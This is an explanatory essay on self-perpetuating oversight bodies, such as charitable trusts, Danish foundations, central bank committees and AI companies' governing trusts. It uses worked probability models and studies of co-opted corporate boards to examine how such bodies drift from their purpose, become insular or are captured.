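# Self-Perpetuating Oversight Bodies and the Risk of Drift or Capture over Decades

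## What are self-perpetuating bodies, and what counts as drift or capture?

A self-perpetuating body is a board, trust or committee whose current members choose its new members, a practice called co-optation. Founders have used the form for centuries in charities, colleges, religious orders and town governments, usually because they wanted a purpose to outlast them and did not trust owners, voters or a government to look after it. Most American nonprofit boards work this way, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, and state laws generally let sitting members vote for themselves. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations whose boards mostly choose their own successors control a quarter of Denmark's hundred largest companies.

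Two of the leading AI companies now answer in part to self-perpetuating bodies. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, choose their own successors. So do the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a class of shares that will let it elect most of Anthropic's board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both are too young to show whether such bodies can be expected to keep to their purpose for thirty or fifty years. Older examples can help answer that question once the terms are defined.

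Many writers use "co-optation" differently, to mean that the people a board supervises have won it over, which is better called "capture". Hansmann and Thomsen, for example, use "co-optation" for directors who fall under the sway of a company's managers.

### Degrees of co-optation

Self-perpetuating bodies differ in how much say outsiders have over new members, and some give them none. A court opinion on Justia quotes the bylaws of one such body, a charity for the area around Chattanooga, Tennessee. The bylaws give all the charity's powers to three to five trustees. The first trustees are the people who incorporated the charity, and those people, "or the survivor or survivors of them", name their successors. Read literally, this means one surviving trustee could pick the entire next board.

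In other bodies, the members choose new members but an outsider has to agree. The Bank of Italy uses roughly this system for the posts just below its governor. In January 2026 the bank's council, acting on the governor's proposal, picked a new director general and a new deputy, both from inside the bank. The director general had worked there since 1990. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Bankitalia* reported that the appointments needed a decree from the President of the Republic, proposed by the prime minister. MNI's *League plots Bank of Italy appointments overhaul* describes a plan by the League, then a governing party, to copy Germany, where the federal government and the upper house of parliament share the appointments. If nobody uses the veto, the insiders' choice stands, so the written rule shows only part of how such a body works.

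A founder can also divide the power to fill board seats. Some Danish foundations reserve one or more seats for the founder's descendants or for people whom an outside organisation appoints, and the board fills the rest. At the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewery, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board, so the foundation is not self-perpetuating. But the Academy is, because it elects its own members, as learned academies generally do.

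Finally, some boards have a real electorate that seldom decides anything. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) described how this happens in large companies. At the end of 1929, the biggest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one per cent of its shares. Such a stockholder could skip the annual election, cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, which handed the vote to a committee the managers had appointed. Most votes cast therefore went the way the managers wanted. Means wrote that managers could "virtually dictate their own successors" and so become a self-perpetuating body while owning very little of the company. The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

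The table places five kinds of body on this scale.

| Body | Who fills a seat | Degree of co-optation |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Sitting trustees, unless the deed names someone else | Members choose alone |
| Religious order | Full members vote on novices and elect a superior; a higher church authority often has to confirm the superior | Members choose, subject to consent |
| Cooperative board | The cooperative's members vote, often on names that the sitting board has put forward | Elected in form; co-opted in practice where incumbents control nominations |
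| Central bank committee | Usually the government or parliament | Mostly off the scale |
| AI company's trust (Anthropic's) | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Members choose alone |

Most central bank committees are not self-perpetuating, because governments appoint them. Even in Italy, where the bank's council gives an opinion, the government picks the governor, as it did in the case covered by 9colonne's *Fabio Panetta pioneering Italy's financial frontier*. The few exceptions are included here because economists have studied closely who should choose central bankers. In *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, Romelli (2024) scores the laws of 155 countries. A bank gets full marks on appointments when its own board, or shareholders other than the government, choose the governor, and zero when one or more ministers do. A self-perpetuating board can therefore earn the top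 score for independence on appointments, but the same notes recommend that separate bodies share in the choice, for balance.

The US Federal Reserve is partly self-perpetuating. Local member banks elect some of each regional bank's directors, and the Board of Governors in Washington appoints others (New York Fed, *Board of Directors*). The directors who don't represent the banks then choose the regional bank's president, subject to the governors' approval (Federal Reserve, 2016). The New York president has a permanent seat on the committee that sets interest rates, and the other regional presidents take turns (Marketplace, *A guide to the Federal Reserve's board of directors*, 2019). The governors also sit on that committee, so some of its members can veto candidates who would join them. But the US president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them, which gives voters indirect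 influence.

### The case for and against

The usual reason for choosing a self-perpetuating body is continuity. Members who care about a purpose can look for successors who care about it too, and no single election or sale of shares can replace them all. Foundation-owned companies, in which a foundation with no owners of its own holds the controlling votes, provide some support for this. Thomsen finds that they replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than companies with other owners. Another reason is expertise, since people who have run a hospital are probably better than the public at judging who else could govern one.

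Independence also matters, especially for a body that is supposed to restrain someone. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced its trust, only stockholders may elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, so the main legal pressures on directors all favour the stockholders' financial interests. Some corporate lawyers would weaken these powers in all companies, arguing that stockholders disagree among themselves, know too little, and press directors to sacrifice a company's long-term health for this year's share price. A body with no owners avoids that pressure, and if its members also choose their own successors, it avoids pressure from passing political majorities.

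When an organization has no stockholders, most of the rights they would have held disappear rather than pass to the public. An American charity's directors can usually sue one another, and the state attorney general can sue them all, but donors and the people the charity is supposed to help mostly cannot. All fifty states let a nonprofit have voting members who can keep directors in check, writes Arom (2020) in *Members as Monitors*, but typically only clubs, fraternal orders and similar groups have any. Courts or regulators provide some of the missing supervision, though IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies by jurisdiction.

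Nonprofits should be a good test of the argument for freeing boards from shareholders, because their boards already have none. Dent (2014) proposed this test and thought the boards failed it. In a passage that Arom quotes, Dent reports a nearly unanimous view among experts that nonprofit directors are "generally uninformed and disengaged". This weakens the argument, but it is expert opinion about a huge and varied sector, and many of the directors are unpaid volunteers who might be just as disengaged if they had been elected. In Denmark, by contrast, earlier studies cited by Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were, on average, about as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary owners, even though no outsider could remove most of the foundations' directors. One possible reason for the difference is that even a disengaged board can check a company's annual profit,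 while a charity or a safety oversight body has no comparable figure.

Much of the disagreement is about whether electorates do any good where they exist. Brakman Reiser (2003), in *Dismembering Civil Society*, is sceptical. Members take time and money to manage and are unlikely to prevent the scandals that make the news, so a founder who does without them gives up little protection. Brakman Reiser objects to closed boards for another reason, which is that fewer people learn the habits of democracy when fewer organisations practise it. Means's account of the proxy system seems to support the sceptics, but Means also recorded revolts. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of the votes, campaigned among the other stockholders of Standard Oil of Indiana and forced out its chairman. Stockholders of the Childs restaurant chain threw out managers whose opponents accused them of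 trying to turn the customers into vegetarians. Even after twenty years of inactivity, an electorate can still act in a crisis. A purely co-opted board lacks this safeguard, which looks like the more serious loss, especially for a body whose work will matter most in rare emergencies.

### Drift, capture, insularity and lock-in

Suppose a founder sets up a trust to inspect a region's mines for safety and publish its findings. That aim, as stated in the deed, is the trust's founding purpose.

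Drift is a body's gradual move away from its founding purpose without any outsider taking control. Over thirty years, for example, the trustees might come to spend most of the budget on a museum of mining. Capture means that the body comes to serve an interest that it was supposed to check or be independent of. The mine owners might begin to pay for the inspectors' equipment, after which reports on the worst pits stop appearing. Insularity means that a body draws its members, information and contacts more and more from people like those already in it, as when every trustee is a retired engineer who once worked with an earlier trustee. Lock-in means that nobody can any longer correct the body's aims or errors, as when the trustees who like the museum amend the deed so that any return to inspection needs their unanimous vote.

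These can occur separately. An insular board may be faithful to its purpose, and in a few cases its insularity is the reason. Founders who make a deed hard to amend want something close to lock-in, which does harm only once the deed contains a mistake or the wrong people are in control.

Some changes are legitimate adaptation rather than drift. If the trust replaces its caged canaries with gas detectors, it serves the same purpose by different means. If the last mine closes and the inspectors start checking old shafts for collapse, they are still protecting the same people from much the same danger. Most observers would call both changes legitimate. The museum is harder to defend while men are still working underground. The cases differ in whether circumstances had changed enough that the old activity no longer served the purpose, and in whether the new one serves it for reasons that a person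 with no stake in the matter could accept. Reasonable people will still disagree about some cases, and in a self-perpetuating body, the people who judge whether a change was adaptation are generally those who made it or successors they picked.

A charter's wording does little to prevent this. The mine trust could publish a table of regional averages every year, name no mine, and still claim to publish what it finds. Real charters also leave directors wide discretion. The Hempel Foundation in Denmark, whose charter Hansmann and Thomsen quote, must first secure the business of its company and then give from the profits to charity. The charter gives priority to causes connected with shipping and business and leaves the rest to the directors' judgement. Directors could probably cite the same clause to justify putting nearly everything back into the company in one generation and making the foundation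 a large patron of the arts in the next.

Courts are poorly placed to object to drift. As Brakman Reiser explains, American law imposes two main duties on nonprofit directors. The duty of loyalty forbids them to use the organisation for their own benefit, and the duty of care requires ordinary attention and prudence. But under the business judgment rule, a court will not question the substance of a decision that directors made in good faith, with due care, without a conflict of interest, and in the rational belief that it was best for the organisation. Trustees of the mine trust who sincerely prefer museums are therefore in much less legal danger than trustees who steal from it.

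### Three tests for the evidence

Stories about boards that strayed from their purpose are easy to find, but most are weaker evidence than they seem. When weighing them, it helps to ask what the board's purpose was, what the board did, and how comparable boards whose members were chosen another way fared.

Identifying drift requires comparing a body's original purpose with what it has done. The purpose has to come from the founding charter, deed or rule. A mission statement written fifty years later may itself be a product of drift, and a body will always look faithful to a purpose its current members have just rewritten. The evidence of what the body did has to come from its spending, appointments and decisions, because the board's own account of its loyalty is the claim being tested.

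Most accounts that blame drift on co-optation lack a fair comparison with bodies whose members are chosen another way. Suppose that a college whose trustees choose their own successors gives up its religious character over sixty years. If colleges whose churches appoint the trustees did the same over that period, co-optation is probably not the cause. Good comparison groups are scarce even where records are excellent. The economists Hansmann and Thomsen had data on 110 foundation-owned Danish companies, but in several industries these were much larger than any company with ordinary investors, so they compared the foundations with one another instead. Founders also do not choose a form at random. Those who let a board choose its own members may differ from other founders in wealth, foresight or purpose, and any of these could affect what happens later. Without a fair comparison, a case can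 still show that a body drifted, but not that a different way of choosing members would have prevented it.

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, affects all of this evidence. Suppose a hundred trusts were founded in 1900, sixty have closed, and thirty of the remaining forty still serve their founders' purpose. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that three quarters stayed faithful, when only thirty of the original hundred both lasted and kept to their purpose. The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled its brewery since 1882, is easier to find and study than a foundation whose brewery failed in 1890. Foundation-owned companies have also typically survived for decades before the foundation takes over, because founders tend to hand them over at the end of their careers. Comparing them with younger companies would credit the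 foundation with some of the founder's success.

Scandals bias the evidence the other way, toward failure. Journalists and courts deal with boards that quarrel, steal or break promises, and hardly anyone writes about a trust that has paid for the same school since its founding. Survival is also weak evidence that a body has kept to its purpose, since one that follows its donors' changing tastes may well outlast one that sticks to an unfashionable purpose.

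## What do mathematical models predict when members choose their successors?

Fair comparisons are scarce in the historical record, but a mathematical model can isolate the effect of co-optation. Suppose a board has three "keepers", who hold to the founding purpose as the deed states it, and two "revisers", who would like to reinterpret it. Members leave one at a time, every seat is equally likely to fall vacant, and nobody changes their mind. The outcome then depends on how the board fills each empty seat.

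### A board of five

Suppose the members don't try to favour their own side but recruit from people they know, so the newcomer shares the view of one of the four remaining members, picked at random. On a board of three keepers and two revisers, a keeper leaves with probability 3/5 and the newcomer then copies a reviser with probability 2/4, so the chance of moving to 2–3 is 3/10. A reviser leaves with probability 2/5 and a keeper follows with probability 3/4, so the chance of moving to 4–1 is also 3/10. The balance stays the same in the other 4/10 of cases. On a 4–1 board, the chance of a move is 1/5 in each direction, and the chance of no change is 3/5. Once all five agree, newcomers have no one to copy the other view from, so the board stays uniform permanently.

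Let T be the average number of appointments before a 3–2 board becomes uniform, and S the average for a 4–1 board. It makes no difference to the wait which side is ahead, so a move from 3–2 to 2–3 leaves T still to go. Counting the next appointment and then whatever remains:

T = 1 + (4/10)T + (3/10)T + (3/10)S

S = 1 + (3/5)S + (1/5)T

The first line simplifies to T = S + 10/3 and the second to 2S = 5 + T. Together they give S = 25/3 and T = 35/3, or about 11.7 appointments. If members serve ten years on average, a five-seat board makes one appointment every two years, so it would take about 23 years to become uniform.

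The revisers have a 2/5 chance of ending up with the whole board. At every step the number of keepers is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its average stays at three. The number eventually reaches either five or zero. For the average to be three, it must reach five with probability 3/5 and zero with probability 2/5.

Now suppose that members vote for their own side, and that the departing member votes too. The three keepers always outvote the two revisers, so every new member is a keeper and the balance changes only when a reviser leaves. At 3–2, that happens with probability 2/5 per appointment, an average wait of 2.5 appointments. At 4–1, the probability falls to 1/5 and the average wait rises to five. The board therefore always ends up with only keepers, on average after 7.5 appointments, or about 15 years.

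A small change in the rules changes this result. Suppose the departing member has no vote and the remaining members settle ties by a coin toss. If a keeper leaves a 3–2 board, the other four are tied 2–2. From 3–2, the next appointment therefore leads to 4–1 with probability 4/10, leaves the board at 3–2 with probability 3/10, and gives the revisers a 3–2 majority with probability 3/10. Ties are no longer possible once one side holds four seats, so the first side to reach four eventually wins all five. If p is the keepers' chance of winning from 3–2, then p = 4/10 + (3/10)p + (3/10)(1 − p), which gives p = 7/10. The average wait is still 7.5 appointments, because whichever side leads 3–2 has the same 2/5 chance of extending its lead at each appointment.

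| How the board fills a seat | Average appointments until all five agree | Chance that the two revisers' view prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer copies a random remaining member | 11.7 | 40% |
| Members back their own side; departing member votes | 7.5 | 0% |
| Members back their own side; departing member has no vote; a coin settles ties | 7.5 | 30% |

So a board can become insular even if no member prefers candidates like themselves, and a board whose majority supports the founding purpose can still lose that purpose by chance alone. When members vote for their own side, chance no longer decides the outcome, but whichever side has the majority keeps it. If the revisers had started with three seats, the same rule would have locked in their view.

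Larger boards take longer to become unanimous. For a nine-seat board split 5–4, the same method gives an average of 45.7 appointments under random copying and 18.75 when the majority always picks its own side. With ten-year terms, that is about 51 and 21 years.

### Requiring more votes

*Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) treats each member's opinion as a point on a line, which allows for degrees of disagreement. In its model of a fixed-size committee, a member comes up for renewal and the other members compare that person with one challenger. Each prefers whichever of the two is closer to their own opinion, an assumption based on sociological research into people's preference for others like themselves. Members equally close to both count as supporting the challenger. Under what the paper calls majority rule, the challenger needs votes from at least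 half of the other members. The analysis covers the worst case, in which an adversary may choose both the seat that comes up and the challenger for it.

Under that rule the committee can end up any distance from where it began, even if every member always votes for the closer candidate. For example, suppose a committee has members at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the member at 1 faces a challenger at 6. The members at 2 and 3 vote to keep their colleague, who is closer to them, but those at 4 and 5 vote for the challenger. Two votes from the four other members are enough, so the committee now stands at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The adversary can then replace the member at 2 with a challenger at 7, and so on. After five replacements no original member remains, and after a hundred the committee stands at 101 to 105.

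Requiring one more vote stops this. If the challenger needs three of the four others, the member at 3 becomes decisive and will not accept anyone further away than the colleague at 1, so the most extreme challenger who can succeed is at 5. Suppose the adversary keeps replacing the lowest member with the furthest challenger who can still win. The committee becomes 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and then 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, and after eight replacements it stops changing at 7, 7, 7, 8, 8. Its median, the opinion of the middle member, has moved from 3 to 7 and can go no further.

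The proof uses the sum of the members' distances from the median, which is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6 in the original committee. With the extra vote required, each unit the median moves reduces this total by at least one, so no sequence of challengers can move the median past 9, six units from where it started. Under the weaker rule, each replacement left the total at 6, so the adversary could keep moving the median indefinitely. For a committee of 2k + 1 members whose opinions originally span a distance D, the paper's general, somewhat looser bound is that the median never moves more than D × k beyond the outermost original member. With ℓ extra votes, the corresponding limit for a member near the middle falls to D × k/(2ℓ − 1). If all the other members must agree, no newcomer can be further than D outside the original range.

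The word "majority" can mislead here, because two votes out of four is a tie, and most boards would say that a candidate with that result had failed. On a board with an odd number of seats, requiring "one extra vote" therefore just means requiring an ordinary majority of the other members. On a board with an even number of seats, an ordinary majority of the other members, such as three out of five, is the rule that allows unlimited movement. For a five- or seven-seat board, the practical lesson is only that ties should not go to the challenger.

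Higher thresholds can make a member impossible to remove. Alon and colleagues also found that a committee of 4k + 3 members can contain someone whom no sequence of challengers could dislodge only if removal takes at least 3k + 3 votes, a share that approaches three quarters as the committee grows. The share is much higher on small boards: twelve of the other fourteen members on a board of fifteen, nine of ten on a board of eleven, and all six on a board of seven.

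The protected member sits in the middle of a badly divided board. For example, a board might have three members at 0, 1 and 2, one at 50, and three at 98, 99 and 100, with a rule that nobody loses a seat unless all six others agree. A challenger to the member at 50 would need the support of both camps, but any position closer to one camp is further from the other. Neither camp can gradually move towards the centre either, because its own members must approve each replacement.

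The protection fails if one dissent is allowed. The member at 2 will accept a challenger at 4 in place of the colleague at 0, and only the member at 1 objects. Next, the member at 4 will accept a challenger at 7 in place of the one at 1, and the steps get longer each time. After seven replacements, members past 50 hold two of the seats that began on the left, and the eighth vote removes the member in the middle. The model assumes that nobody dies or retires. Members of a real board eventually leave even if their colleagues cannot remove them, so the theorem is more relevant to reappointment and removal than to permanent control.

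The result is quite different if the group adds members and nobody leaves. In this version of the model, opinions lie between 0 and 1, and two candidates with random opinions apply at a time. If admission requires unanimity, the newcomers become more and more extreme. Suppose the members range from 0.1 to 0.9. They can all prefer the same candidate only if both candidates are near the same end. At the lower end, the midpoint between the candidates must be below 0.1, so the one admitted, who is always the milder of the two, must be below 0.2. This result seems to depend heavily on the forced choice between two people. A board that could keep looking until it found a candidate near the middle would not have this problem.

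With simple majority voting, the growing group eventually becomes centred on the middle of the population, whatever its founders thought, but the process is extremely slow. By the paper's estimate, a group of about 500 with a median of 0.25 would have to grow to some 220,000 members before its median reached 0.40.

### A founder's veto

In a model by Alon and colleagues, a founder's veto can fail to keep the group near the founder's position. The founder sits at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and of two candidates, only the one closer to the founder can be considered. That candidate enters if a large enough share of the members prefers them to the other one. When the required share is below one half, the group settles on the founder's side of the middle. When it is above one half, the newcomers get closer and closer to 0, the opposite end from the founder.

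This happens because a member far from the founder will back the founder's choice only when the other candidate is even further from the founder than the member is. A demanding quota therefore admits people mainly from pairs in which both candidates are far from the founder. As the group fills with such people, the pairs that can produce a new member move further from the founder. The founder in this model can choose the better of two candidates but cannot refuse both, whereas a real veto-holder usually could.

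*Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power* (Feldheim and Feldheim, 2018) studied the same process for any distribution of opinions in the population. It proved that the group always settles into a stable mix of opinions, which depends on the population as well as the quota. If opinions are spread evenly and the quota is exactly one half, chance determines the final mix, so two groups with identical rules could end up permanently different. If opinions follow a bell curve, the group does not move to an extreme.

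The analysis also covers a population in which most people are close to the founder and a few are very far away. If the average person is at distance 1 from the founder, the formula gives an average distance for members of about 0.6 when the quota is one half and about 2.5 when it is nine tenths. A high quota still moves the group away from its founder, but only to a limited distance. Under these assumptions, a founder who wants loyal successors would do better to combine a veto with a low quota than with a supermajority.

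### Members who think ahead

All of these results assume that members vote for whoever is closest to them, but a shrewd trustee also considers how the newcomer will vote next time. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, studies this in a deliberately simple club. One vote is enough to admit anyone, nobody leaves, the list of candidates never changes, and everybody knows when the club will dissolve. Each member regards every other person as either a friend or an enemy. A friend's presence in the club adds one point per round to the member's score, and an enemy's subtracts very slightly more than one. Since any member can admit a friend alone, members seem to have no reason to vote for an enemy.

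Their "helpful enemy" example shows that there can be. A founder has five friends, each with one friend of their own, whom I will call a guest.

The five guests all like one further person, D, and D likes only E. Everyone else is an enemy, and the club lasts four rounds. If the founder admits only the five friends at once, they bring in their guests in the next round. The friends would hesitate if they expected the guests to admit D, but the guests will wait until the last round to do so, because D would bring in E. So the founder also admits E at the start. The friends foresee that their guests would then have nothing to lose by admitting D early, so they keep the guests out until the final round. Ignoring the small extra penalty for enemies, the founder scores 11 points, compared with 4 for admitting only the five friends at once and 10 for admitting them one round later.

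The example shows that a vote may not reveal what a member thinks of a candidate, though no real board works like this and the exact scores mean little. In another of the paper's examples, two founders each have a friend who would bring in unwelcome people. If only one founder admits their friend early, that founder gains a point and the other loses three. If both do, each loses four. Rules that look harmless for a single election can therefore create conflict between members when there are several.

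Members who look ahead can also keep a body from changing at all. In *Dynamic voting in clubs*, Roberts (2015) models members who vote on how large their club should be. People join in a fixed order of seniority, and those further down the list prefer a larger club. Roberts proves that the club does what its median member wants, that its size moves in only one direction, and that it eventually stops changing, possibly at a size its median member dislikes.

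Suppose a club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12. A club of 12 would have a different median member, who would cut it to 10 and keep it there. If the original median member's loss each year is the square of the distance from their ideal size, staying at 13 means a loss of 1 every year. Moving to 12 means no loss for the first year and a loss of 4 every year after that. The median member therefore votes to stay unless next year matters less than a quarter as much as this year. Roberts's model concerns size, not opinions, but the same reasoning could lead trustees to keep a rule that most of them think is mistaken, because amending it would change who makes the next amendment. This mild form of lock-in can occur even when changes don't require a supermajority.

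### Majority or unanimity?

Trustees usually care about both a candidate's ability and which side the candidate will take. An early version of Cai and Feng's *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics* includes both concerns in a model of a three-member club. In each period the three members admit one newcomer, and then one of the three, chosen at random, leaves. Able recruits benefit everybody. Each person also belongs to one of two camps, and the majority camp shares out a fixed prize, such as research money or prestigious posts. Members lose time with every candidate they reject.

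Under majority voting, two patterns can persist. In the "collegial" pattern, the majority holds the other camp's candidates to a higher standard but admits those who meet it, and control changes hands from time to time. In the "glass ceiling" pattern, a 2–1 majority rejects every candidate from the other camp, however able, so the camp that starts in control keeps it permanently. But members of a 3–0 club prefer recruits from the other camp, because one outsider cannot threaten their control and the prize is then split between two people instead of three.

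Which pattern appears depends on how much the prize matters compared with ability and the burden of searching. Suppose each rejection sets a member back by one hundredth of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. The glass ceiling becomes possible when the prize exceeds about 41 per cent of that difference, and the collegial pattern disappears at about 50 per cent. Between those levels, either pattern is possible and the outcome depends on what members expect, because those who believe the other camp would shut them out for ever have good reason to shut it out first.

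Unanimity gives each camp a veto, so candidates from both face high standards. This helps when the camps have little to fight over. Sitting members tend to settle for mediocre recruits, because the burden of searching falls on them and they will leave before the club has had the full benefit of a better one. Mutual suspicion makes them pickier, and the club can do better than one with no factions. When the camps have a lot to fight over, unanimity can harm the club badly. The lone minority member may veto everyone from the majority's camp, or both camps may veto so often that seats stay empty for long periods. Cai and Feng therefore judged majority voting the better rule for some deeply divided clubs.

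The published version, by Cai, Feng and Weng (2018), also titled *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, favours unanimity for long-term welfare and finds that moderately divided organisations do better than either harmonious or very divided ones. Some of the detail depends on the model's assumptions. In the *Online Appendix* to that article (Cai, Feng and Weng, 2017), the glass ceiling vanishes if candidates' ability has no upper limit, since somebody will eventually be too good to turn away. Unanimity's advantage over a club without factions survives several changes to the assumptions, but only while division is low. At least one of these checks compares the best pattern available under each rule, which a real board might not reach.

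A larger difficulty in applying the result to oversight is that "welfare" in this model means able members found at low cost. A board of brilliant people who had abandoned the founding purpose would score very well.

### Persuasion, pressure and a written purpose

None of these models contains a charter. Their members carry fixed preferences into the room and never persuade one another, and no court, journalist or donor leans on them. It is possible to get a rough idea of how much this matters by returning to the board of five and its random copying. There, whenever the balance changed, it was equally likely to shift towards the keepers or the revisers. Suppose instead that the deed carries some weight with members when they choose, so that shifts towards the keepers are more likely by three to two. If g is the odds of losing a keeper relative to gaining one, here 2/3, the standard formula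 for a lopsided random walk gives the keepers' chance of winning from three seats:

(1 − g³)/(1 − g⁵) = 0.81

Without the tilt, the keepers' chance was 0.60. The pressure could also work against them, perhaps because the people the board oversees are likeable and know many plausible candidates. If the odds are three to two against the keepers, g is 3/2 and their chance falls to 0.36. A modest influence on each appointment, too weak to decide any one of them, is enough to make the keepers more likely to lose than to win.

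Persuasion could work in either direction. The keepers could win over a newcomer, even one a reviser proposed, and the revisers could win over a sitting keeper, which no rule about admission can prevent. If someone outside the board always fills one of the five seats, the four co-opted members can no longer make the board uniform by themselves, though they can still outvote the fifth.

A tilt of this size would be very hard to detect. A five-seat board with ten-year terms makes about 25 appointments in 50 years, and on average no more than 15 of them would change the balance. Odds of three to two would produce about nine shifts one way and six the other, a split that could easily occur by chance on a board under no pressure.

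## What makes a board insular or open to capture?

In the models, a slight bias in each appointment was enough to decide which side ended up controlling the board. Nobody seems to have measured such a bias on a self-perpetuating oversight body. The nearest evidence comes from company boards, a few classic studies of political parties and public agencies, and experiments in which people watched a spot of light in a dark room.

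### Recruiting people like oneself

Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, found that new company directors were likely to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to the sitting directors when the board was more powerful. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Who Shall Succeed?*, reported that powerful boards also tended to choose chief executives closer to their own profile.

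The 1995 study also found that chief executives who were more like their boards tended to get more generous pay contracts, so resemblance may not be harmless. This is only a correlation, and someone's demographic profile is weak evidence of their view of a founding purpose. Still, the finding suggests a simple check on a self-perpetuating body. If the sitting members really choose the newcomers, the newcomers should resemble them, so if newcomers start to resemble the managers whom the body oversees, those managers may have more say over appointments than the charter gives them.

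Selection is only one way for a group to become uniform. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider, in *The People Make the Place* (1987), described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisations pick those who seem to fit, and people leave if they turn out not to fit. At the mine-safety trust that came to prefer its museum, an engineer who thinks the museum is a waste of money is unlikely to seek a seat, unlikely to get one, and likely to resign after a few years of losing votes.

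Schneider and three colleagues tested part of this in 1998 with personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation were more alike than would be expected by chance. The researchers could not tell from the data which of the three steps was responsible, or whether people had grown alike after joining. Attrition may matter most for a small board. In the simple models, everyone was equally likely to leave. If instead each minority member of the five-seat board were twice as likely to leave as each majority member, and members voted for candidates from their own side, the average wait for unanimity would fall from 7.5 appointments to 4.75.

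### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A director may also go easy on a chief executive out of gratitude for the seat. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested this on about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010. They classed directors as "co-opted" if they had joined after the current chief executive took office, and measured capture by the co-opted share of the board. This measure therefore reflects the chief executive's influence, not co-optation by fellow members. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) attributes such directors' loyalty partly to the social norm of reciprocity.

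On average, 47 per cent of directors were co-opted in this sense, although 69 per cent counted as independent by the usual definition, which excludes employees and people with other ties to the company. The table shows what happened when the co-opted share rose by one standard deviation (32 percentage points) and whether each result held up in a natural experiment.

| Outcome | Change when the co-opted share rises by 32 points | Natural experiment |
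|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Almost two thirds weaker | Same direction, borderline significance |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, about $345,000 a year | Same direction, clearly significant |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, not significant | No clear effect |
| Capital spending | 3% higher | Same direction, not significant |

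The natural experiment began in 2002, when the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ proposed that every listed company have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who had all arrived after the chief executive. This raised the co-opted share of their boards for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance. Coles and colleagues compared these companies with those that already complied, assuming that the other reforms of that year affected both groups alike. Their estimate implies that moving from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board would more than double the chief executive's pay, an effect whose direction is more believable than its size, which is hard to take literally.

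The dismissal result calls for more caution. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the study counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. In the same regression, chief executives whose companies had kept pace with the market were more likely to leave early under a heavily co-opted board. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that loyal directors protect the chief executive, and it may be partly due to the crude definition of dismissal.

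In the study, independent directors who had joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, much like other co-opted directors. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive, and so had usually taken part in the hiring, were associated with stronger monitoring. A rule that members must have no financial ties to the company would not distinguish between these two groups.

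*The bright side of co-opted boards* makes a case for weak monitoring by linking co-opted boards to more innovation, on the theory that managers take more worthwhile risks when one bad year won't get them fired. Hasan and Miah (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* and found co-opted boards linked both to higher research spending and to financial misstatements and misconduct. In a separate research summary, Miah (2025) adds that co-opted boards also block discipline from outside the company. Patience with managers may be good for a drug company's laboratory, but it is much less attractive in a body whose job is to stop managers from taking certain risks.

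The measure also cannot distinguish a captured body from a vigilant one when a founder still runs the company, as at Anthropic. In that case, every overseer arrived after the chief executive, so the co-opted share is always 100 per cent.

### When survival becomes the aim

A body can lose its purpose even if nobody tries to capture it. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this happens to nearly every large organisation. His main case was Germany's Social Democratic Party. A mass party cannot settle everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn the procedures and control the newspapers and funds, while ordinary members are busy and often grateful to be led. The officials' wages and standing come to depend on the party, so they become wary of anything that might get it banned or split, including the revolution its own programme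 calls for. Michels called the concentration of power in such leaders the "iron law of oligarchy".

The Social Democrats elected their leaders, so if Michels was right, elections alone do not prevent oligarchy. But his law has at least one well-documented exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly unseated incumbents. They thought this competition depended on unusual conditions, including the printers' close social life outside work. A self-perpetuating board has no equivalent of an opposition party unless its charter creates one.

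Michels also conflated the claim that leaders become entrenched with the claim that they give up the organization's purpose, though each needs its own evidence. Entrenched leaders may keep to the purpose, and a small closed leadership could well be more devoted to it than the members are. In 1955 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner objected to the pessimism of this line of work. He argued that if oligarchy keeps returning, people must keep overthrowing it, and a theory should explain both.

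Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) showed how an organisation can be captured by groups whose support it seeks in order to survive. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency set up in 1933 to develop a poor region through dams, electricity and better farming. To win local acceptance, it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their allies. This made the agency more secure, but its partners mainly served better-off farmers and came to influence other policies too, such as how much land around the reservoirs the public would own. Selznick called the process "cooptation", meaning that an organisation takes outsiders into its decision-making to avert a threat to itself.

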